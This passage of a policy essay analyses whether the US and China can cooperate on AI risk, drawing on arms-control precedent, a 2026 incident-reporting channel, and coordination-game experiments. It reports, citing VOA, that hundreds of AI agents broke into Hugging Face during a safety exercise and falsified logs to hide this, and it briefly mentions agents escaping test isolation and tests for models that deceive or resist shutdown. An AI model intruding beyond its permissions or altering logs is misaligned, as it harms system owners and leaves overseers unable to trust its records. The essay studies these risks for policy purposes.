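| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects. Example: long-range missiles since the 1970s | States rely on their own intelligence or restricted inspections. Example: warships |
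| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear material | "Dead zone", where agreements usually fail. Examples: drones and cyber weapons |

A technology can become easier to limit as the way countries use it changes. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for satellites and warheads. The United States wanted to inspect both the missile and space programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known pads, which made the two easier to tell apart. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

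The number of cases is small. Vaynman and Volpe found only two technologies that were ever in the best cell and five in the dead zone. States may also have avoided some limits because they valued the weapons too much, which would have little to do with inspection.

An agreement on AI would need a different dividing line, between dangerous frontier work and everything else, including ordinary military work. But distinguishability and integration would still matter. Poor distinguishability makes a secret sprint harder to detect. High integration makes inspections more revealing and probably also raises s, because a state that cheats can use what it gains in more places.

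### Would a superintelligence project stand apart?

Katzke and Futerman accept that limits on AI in general would probably fail, but they expect limits on superintelligence to be an exception. They argue that a project to build it would need conspicuously large data centres, and that no economy or army could depend on superintelligence before someone had built it. They think states could protect most of their secrets with fairly minor precautions, such as not training these models alongside computers that run military AI.

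Their point about integration applies to superintelligence itself but not to the work that leads to it. In 2026, companies sell access to their most advanced general-purpose models, which programmers use to write software and which can also break into computers. According to VOA, nearly 700 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, then falsified logs to hide what they had done. An inspector checking whether such a company was close to superintelligence would see its commercial secrets and perhaps some of its country's cyber capabilities.

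The training might not look different either. Katzke and Futerman recommend aiming controls at projects that develop the most advanced general-purpose systems, but companies sell these same systems. A company could begin a training run to make a better product and learn only afterwards how powerful the result was. Superintelligence projects therefore seem closer to the dead zone than Katzke and Futerman suggest, and Vaynman and Volpe expected AI to end up there.

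A ceiling on the size of training runs could still separate the games for a while. If it were well above any current run, no company would have to withdraw a product, and s would be small. But commercial models would grow towards it. If the largest run grew fourfold each year, a ceiling ten times the size of today's largest run would start to affect ordinary products after about 20 months.

Governments could also try to make the dangerous work easier to recognise, as happened by accident with missiles. For example, they could require companies to do their largest training runs at dedicated sites that served no customers. Companies would lose money when the chips at these sites stood idle, but inspectors could visit without seeing the rest of the business.

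Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when limits on a technology are impossible to verify, states should consider limits on behaviour. A state can notice an attack on its hospitals without inspecting its rival's models. But it can respond only after the damage is done, which may be tolerable for a hacked hospital but does not protect against an irreversible accident.

### What could the two states agree on?

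Some AI capabilities raise both k and c. A model that is good at hacking is useful to the state that owns it and dangerous to everyone if criminals steal it. An agreement to reduce such a danger may therefore require a state to give up some of its advantage.

The table lists possible subjects of agreement, roughly in order of how much advantage a state would give away.

| Subject | What a state gives up | What both states gain |
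|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Very little, since neither side gains much by letting a machine decide | Less risk of nuclear war by mistake |
| Incident notification | Some embarrassment, and some information about its systems | Less risk of retaliation after an accident |
| Shared safety research | Little for testing methods, more for methods that also improve products | Safer projects on both sides |
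| Security of model weights | Some opportunities to steal the rival's models | Less risk that criminals or terrorists get a dangerous model |
| Limits on automated AI research | Speed in developing every later system | Less risk of a sudden jump that nobody can control |
| Limits on training | The products and weapons that larger models would make possible | A slower approach to dangerous capabilities |

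The subjects at the top are the easiest to separate from ordinary competition, but they do the least to slow the race. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the first in November 2024, when they said that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years* suggests that the statement could be a starting point for agreements on other military uses. However, it was easy to make because a president has minutes, or longer, to decide on a nuclear strike. A wider pledge would require each side to give up more, because a side that needs a human to approve each shot in a drone battle might lose.

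Safety research is easier to share with a rival when it doesn't also make the rival more competitive. Suppose one state could share a training method that makes AI more reliable. Sharing it would reduce each state's expected loss from catastrophe by 0.5, but it would also improve the rival's products, so the rival would gain another 0.3 and the sharer would lose 0.3. Overall, the sharer would gain 0.2 and the rival 0.8. A government that subtracts a fraction r of its rival's gains from its own would therefore refuse if r is above 0.25. If it could instead share a testing method that reduced each state's expected loss by 0.2 and gave the rival no other advantage, it would do so for any r below 1. Tests that show whether a model will deceive its users or resist being switched off are good candidates for sharing. Tests of whether a model can help design a virus are harder to share, because the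 test questions themselves may be dangerous.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI system, so anyone who copies them has the system. Both states would benefit if criminals could not steal them. But better security also hinders the rival's spies, so a state that is behind and hopes to catch up by copying the leader's weights gives up more than the leader does. It also cannot protect open-weight models such as Kimi K3, whose weights are already public.

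A limit on training is easier to check than a limit on automated AI research, but it would hold back ordinary products. A limit on automated research could leave current products on sale while reducing the chance of a sudden jump in capability. But it would be very hard to check, because the agents that do AI research may be the same ones that write ordinary software. Some in China may be interested in such a limit, since the government adviser Gao Wen was willing to restrict systems that could rewrite their own goals. However, if automated research decides who leads in everything else, s is large and the games are no longer separate.

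### The US–China arrangement of September 2026

Washington and Beijing have so far chosen subjects near the top of the table. At their Washington summit on 24 and 25 September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The Chinese foreign ministry called the dialogue the "China-US AI Dialogue" and said it would cover both risks and benefits, according to the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described similar results but said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". It expected the dialogue to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

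It is unclear what the channel covers. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Three experts told VOA what they thought it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an agent that entered websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson would include both deliberate attacks that use AI and accidents during research.

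A government can report an incident only if it knows about it. Triolo said both countries would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments, then agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably hire technical staff. Reporting could be slow, as the Hugging Face break-in shows, because a company may need time to find out what happened if its own agents have altered the logs.

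The timing matters because a state that deliberately attacked its rival could also call the attack an accident. Suppose an AI agent from one country breaks into a power company in the other, and the second country's government thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the attack was deliberate. Suppose also that only 10 per cent of deliberate attackers would report the break-in before the victim noticed it, because a report would help the victim stop the attack.

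| Share of accidents that a government reports before the victim notices | Chance that the attack was deliberate, after a report | Chance that it was deliberate, without a report |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 12% | 55% |
| 80% | 8% | 75% |

When governments usually report accidents, a prompt report is more reassuring and silence is more alarming. If Washington came to rely on the channel and a Chinese company then failed to tell Beijing about an accident, Beijing's silence could make Washington more suspicious than if the channel had never existed. Unless companies reliably report accidents to their own governments, the channel is therefore of little use at first and could become dangerous once governments rely on it.

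### Is the channel too small?

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, calls the summit a missed opportunity. By several accounts, the channel was then only an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical body. The two men also conduct the trade talks, so a tariff dispute could affect whether one takes the other's call about an accident.

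Yang also objects to the model people have in mind, the hotline set up between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis. A few states own nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. AI models spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, Chinese models rose from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. If a business in Brazil used a Chinese model that damaged an American network, Beijing and Washington might not know what had happened. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for infectious disease.

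This objection is a good one against relying on the channel for every kind of accident, but it is weaker for an accident in a large laboratory, where a government can require the company to report and can tell its rival which systems were involved. A hotline may also be the most the two governments could have agreed on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thought the summit's limited results were close to the most that was possible. He said that China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

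Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve talks. In the model, a confident leader thinks small concessions will not shift the ordinary balance. But the same leader has more to lose from a limit on training, and Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

### What happened in November?

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. By the table's criteria, the two sides would give up little by discussing either subject. Bessent did not say in his prepared remarks whether the incident channel was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

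Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department had tightened its chip controls. The meeting went ahead despite the dispute, which is some evidence that the two governments can keep safety talks apart from competition. The main AI result was the unwritten pledge to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's report does not mention a working incident channel or an exchange of testing methods. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese state news agency as saying that Xi asked for joint work against AI security risks.

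Trump told reporters the next day that the leaders had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to Frudd. Bessent said that the pledge to keep a human involved in major military operations had nothing to do with competition, and called the pledge and the AI race "two very different" matters.

That is true only if the pledge requires very little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an adversary does. On 30 September the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. If a human had to study each decision, both armed forces would lose some of the speed they want. If a human only had to approve an operation at the start, they would lose almost no speed, but a machine could still make a fatal mistake during the operation.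 Liao wanted clear rules on which decisions humans must make, because commanders under pressure may simply accept what a machine recommends.

### A treaty that moved the arms race underground

The 1963 nuclear test ban is a good precedent for separating a shared danger from a rivalry. American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere were spreading radioactive fallout around the world. After the dispute over inspections that Daley describes, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground.

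The treaty satisfied both conditions for separation. Each country could detect a large atmospheric test from a distance, so neither had to admit inspectors. Each could also keep developing warheads, so complying put neither at a disadvantage. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced the fallout but not the danger of nuclear war.

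The Shenzhen pledge lacks both features that made the test ban work. Neither government can see from outside whether a human or a machine made a decision in the other's command centre. The two leaders also have not identified a safer way to get the same military advantage, whereas underground testing gave states a safer way to develop warheads.

A closer equivalent would be a rule that companies may test hacking agents only on computers cut off from the internet. Companies could still develop the agents, so they would give up little advantage, and accidents like the Hugging Face break-in would be less likely. But a badly isolated test, unlike an atmospheric explosion, may go unnoticed until an agent escapes. The rule also wouldn't address systems that are safe in tests but dangerous in use.

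The two cases also differ in what happens when other states refuse to join. France and China did not sign the test ban and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Fallout follows the sum rule, so their tests added to the total, but the treaty still prevented most of what the superpowers would have released. Loss of control of AI may follow the weakest-link rule instead. Washington and Beijing could then fully comply with an agreement on their most dangerous work and still face much of the danger if a third country caught up.

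## How do people behave in these games?

Under the weakest-link rule, everyone's safety depends on the least careful project. Economists have tested how people behave under this rule by paying them to play a simple game. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put students at Texas A&M University in groups of 14 to 16. Each student chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. After each round, the students learned the lowest level anyone in their group had chosen, then played again.

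Each player earned 60 cents a round, plus 20 cents for every unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for every unit of their own. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. Nobody could gain by choosing a lower number than the rest of the group, so the game was a stag hunt with many players and seven options.

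Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, summarises what happened.

| Version of the game | Result |
|---|---|
| Groups of 14 to 16 | 72 per cent of players reached the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Large groups, when a player's own effort cost nothing | 84 per cent chose the highest effort at once, and 96 per cent by the fifth round |
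| Large groups, after the cost returned | 84 per cent reached the lowest effort within five rounds |
| Pairs who stayed together | 90 per cent reached the highest effort within seven rounds |
| Pairs who changed partners every round | No clear trend |

### Why did pairs succeed where large groups failed?

Suppose players could choose only 1 or 7. Choosing 7 instead of 1 earns a player 60 cents more if everyone else also chooses 7, and 60 cents less if anyone does not. It is worthwhile if the player thinks there is more than a 50 per cent chance that everyone else will choose 7. If the others decide independently, how confident the player must be that each of them will choose 7 rises quickly with their number.

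| Number of other players | Confidence needed in each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 71% |
| 5 | 87% |
| 15 | 95% |

In the running example, a state with k = 2 and c = 4 also has to be 50 per cent confident that its rival will hold back. If a third state could build equally dangerous AI and k stayed the same, the first state would have to be 71 per cent confident that each of the other two would hold back. A government that cannot control its own companies creates the same problem, because its rival has to trust every company as well as the government.

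Players in a fixed pair could also lead by example. A player whose partner had chosen 1 could choose 7 in the next round, at a cost of 60 cents. If the partner followed, the player would recover the money in one more round and profit after that. In a large group, one player's extra effort did nothing unless everyone else raised theirs too. Crawford thinks players in the other versions used past rounds mainly to predict what others would do, with little hope of influencing them.

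This is encouraging for the United States and China, which are more like a fixed pair than a crowd of strangers. But a student who chose 7 too early lost 60 cents and could try again a minute later, while a state that holds back too early might not get a second chance if its rival's lead proves decisive.

The third row of the table is less encouraging. These players had just seen their group settle on the highest effort when effort was free, but this did not help once effort had a cost again. The early US–China agreements on AI also ask each side to give up very little. If states behave like these students, keeping such agreements will not persuade either side that the other would keep a more demanding one.

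Showing players everyone's choices, instead of only the lowest, seems to have made little difference. But the players saw a low choice only after it had done its damage, so this result is not evidence against inspections that give early warning.

In a related experiment, earnings depended mainly on the group's median effort, so one careless player could not spoil the result. Almost every group settled at the median of its first round, whether high or low, whereas a good start made no difference in the large weakest-link groups. If the danger from AI depended on the typical project, an early habit of caution could last.

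Crawford had little doubt that others could reproduce these results, although later experiments with coordination games have been more mixed. Even if the results are reliable, they come from players with no temptation to cheat. A government with prisoner's dilemma payoffs would be harder to persuade than these students. The players could also read their exact payoffs from a table, and they could earn at most about $35 in a typical two-hour session.

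### What if the group must reach a target?

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) studied a game in which careful players can make up for careless ones. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, six people each received €40 and had ten rounds to raise €120 between them. Each player could give €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reached the target, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing that money, depending on the version of the game.

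An equal share of the target is €20. The table shows what a player can expect to keep.

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | €20 | €36 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 |
| 90% | €20 | €4 |

Only the last row gives a group that cares about money a clear reason to meet the target, and even then only about half of the groups succeeded. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people gave more when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. A group that narrowly fails ends up worse off than if nobody had given anything. If a group raises €114, its players have an average of €21 left each, which a 90 per cent risk of loss reduces to an expected €2.10. Had they given nothing, each would have expected €4.

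One likely cause of these failures is that players gain by waiting for others to pay. Suppose five players give €2 in each of the first five rounds and the sixth gives nothing. The group has €50 and needs €70 more. If the five cover the rest, each gives another €14 and keeps €16. If they give up, each keeps €30 but has a 90 per cent chance of losing it. They are therefore better off paying, which lets the sixth player keep all €40.

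Each player therefore has a reason to hold out, as in chicken. If two players give nothing, the other four can still just reach the target. If three give nothing, the other three will have contributed €30 in total after five rounds and can add at most €60, so the group fails.

For AI, the experiment suggests that a frightening accident would make governments try harder, but perhaps not hard enough. The experiment probably understates the difficulty, since the players knew the target, the deadline and the exact chance of disaster, and governments know none of these. But governments can negotiate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020) reports that groups in a similar game did better when players could communicate their feelings and expectations. Talking did not change the free riders, but it helped willing players keep going after the group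 had fallen behind.

The paper concludes that climate negotiators may achieve more by building on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. That is reasonable if willing countries can make up for unwilling ones, but it is poor advice for AI if one reckless project is enough to cause a disaster, because then the unworried government most needs persuading.

### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

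Two governments may agree that sufficiently advanced AI would be dangerous and still disagree about how advanced it would have to be. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this problem for climate change in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Groups still cooperated when they were uncertain how much harm a catastrophe would do, but cooperation collapsed when they were uncertain about the threshold at which it would happen.

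A change to the €120 game shows why. Suppose the chance of loss is 90 per cent if the group falls short, but the target is equally likely to be anywhere between €60 and €180. The table shows what one player can expect to keep.

| | Target known to be €120 | Target between €60 and €180 |
|---|---|---|
| All six players give €20 (R) | €20 | €11 |
| The others give €20 and this player gives nothing (T) | €4 | €16 |
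| Nobody gives anything (P) | €4 | €4 |
| This player gives €20 and the others give nothing (S) | €2 | €2 |

When players know the target, every share is needed, so a player who withholds theirs almost certainly loses everything. When players don't know the target, as in the second column, they face a prisoner's dilemma. The last €20 lowers the chance of falling short only from 67 to 50 per cent, so a selfish player keeps the money.

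Uncertainty about the harm does not have this effect. Suppose the target is known, but the chance of losing everything after a failure is equally likely to be 80 or 100 per cent. A player who withholds €20 keeps €4 on average, so paying is still better.

Suppose that AI advances in steps. A state that takes a step alone improves its position by 2, and at some step the technology causes a disaster that harms each state by 20. If both governments know that the next step will cause the disaster, k is 2 and c is 20. The game is then a stag hunt, and each state needs to be only 10 per cent confident that the other will stop to have reason to stop too.

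If the fatal step is equally likely to be any of the next twenty, the next one has a 5 per cent chance of causing the disaster. Then c is 1, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each safe step leaves fewer steps that could be the fatal one, so c slowly rises. After ten safe steps, the next has a 10 per cent chance of being fatal, c reaches 2, and the temptation to go on alone disappears. But two states that followed this reasoning would have had only an even chance of surviving those ten steps.

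Evidence about where the danger begins could therefore do more for cooperation than a more precise estimate of the harm. Evidence that the harm would be much greater on average could also help. In the example, raising the disaster's harm from 20 to 60 would make c equal to 3 at the first step, which would turn the game into a stag hunt.

An agreed ceiling on training runs would not recreate the first column of the table, because slightly exceeding it would add only a little danger.

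Barrett and Dannenberg think their result helps explain why countries adopt a collective climate goal and then act as if they were blind to the risk. The result may not apply as well to AI, because the experimenter tells players the range in which the threshold lies, while governments have to estimate it. A government that wants to press ahead can choose a more convenient estimate. Governments can also fund safety research that moves the threshold further away, which laboratory players cannot do.

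### Acting out the AI race

Role-playing exercises are less precise than these experiments but closer to the subject. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. In the standard format, four teams represented two states and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams chose policies and research projects at the same time and could keep some of them secret.

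Several patterns resemble the theory's predictions. Races often split the teams into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing bloc used military action to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI. This is the preventive motive that commitment problems create. Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games, which supports the view that a lead in AI is hard to keep.

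Cooperation was possible but fragile. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it in private. Players sometimes signed agreements they were secretly breaking. Negotiations near the end of the game usually failed to satisfy both states, and when players did reach a hurried deal, they often broke it in the closing minutes.

Those last-minute betrayals may be partly a product of the format, because the players could tell the game was about to end. Real governments could behave the same way if they became convinced that AGI was weeks away.

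The facilitators' own views also changed. They became more worried that an AI race could cause a war, but more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They came to think that the best outcomes often require such guarantees for both democratic and non-democratic governments. If the likely loser of the race believed such a guarantee, it would fear coming second less.

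Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided on the spot what the players' actions achieved, and wrote the paper. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. The players came mostly from universities, training courses, think tanks and student groups, and many were already interested in the risks of AI.

Some of the findings also follow from the rules. The designers made companies outrun governments unless the governments acted early, so it is not surprising that regulation usually came too late. When several teams built the most advanced AI, each rolled dice to see whether its system was safe, and the story ended badly if any roll failed. The game therefore has the weakest-link rule built in and cannot test it. It is most useful for showing how informed people think a crisis might unfold, including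 moves that a two-by-two table leaves out, such as bribing a rival's researchers, but not for estimating how likely those moves are.

### How do AI models choose?

Researchers have also given such games to AI models. *GT-HarmBench* tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier on 1,535 scenarios, with each model playing against a copy of itself. The results show how AI models choose when a prompt describes a dilemma, but they are not evidence of how governments would choose.

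| Game | How often the models chose the best joint outcome |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% |
| Stag hunt | 57% |
| Chicken | 77% |
| No conflict (similar to harmony) | 100% |

The averages hide large differences between models. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. When the researchers removed the story and left only the payoffs, most models defected in that game. An official who asked a model for advice about a rival could therefore get a different answer by switching models or by adding a table of payoffs to the question.

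The researchers also changed the rules for six of the models. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the share of good outcomes across all the games by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped less overall, and they did harm in chicken. Once a model learned that the other side would swerve, it often drove straight. Head-on collisions rose from 6 per cent of games to 26 per cent with messages and 38 per cent with contracts.
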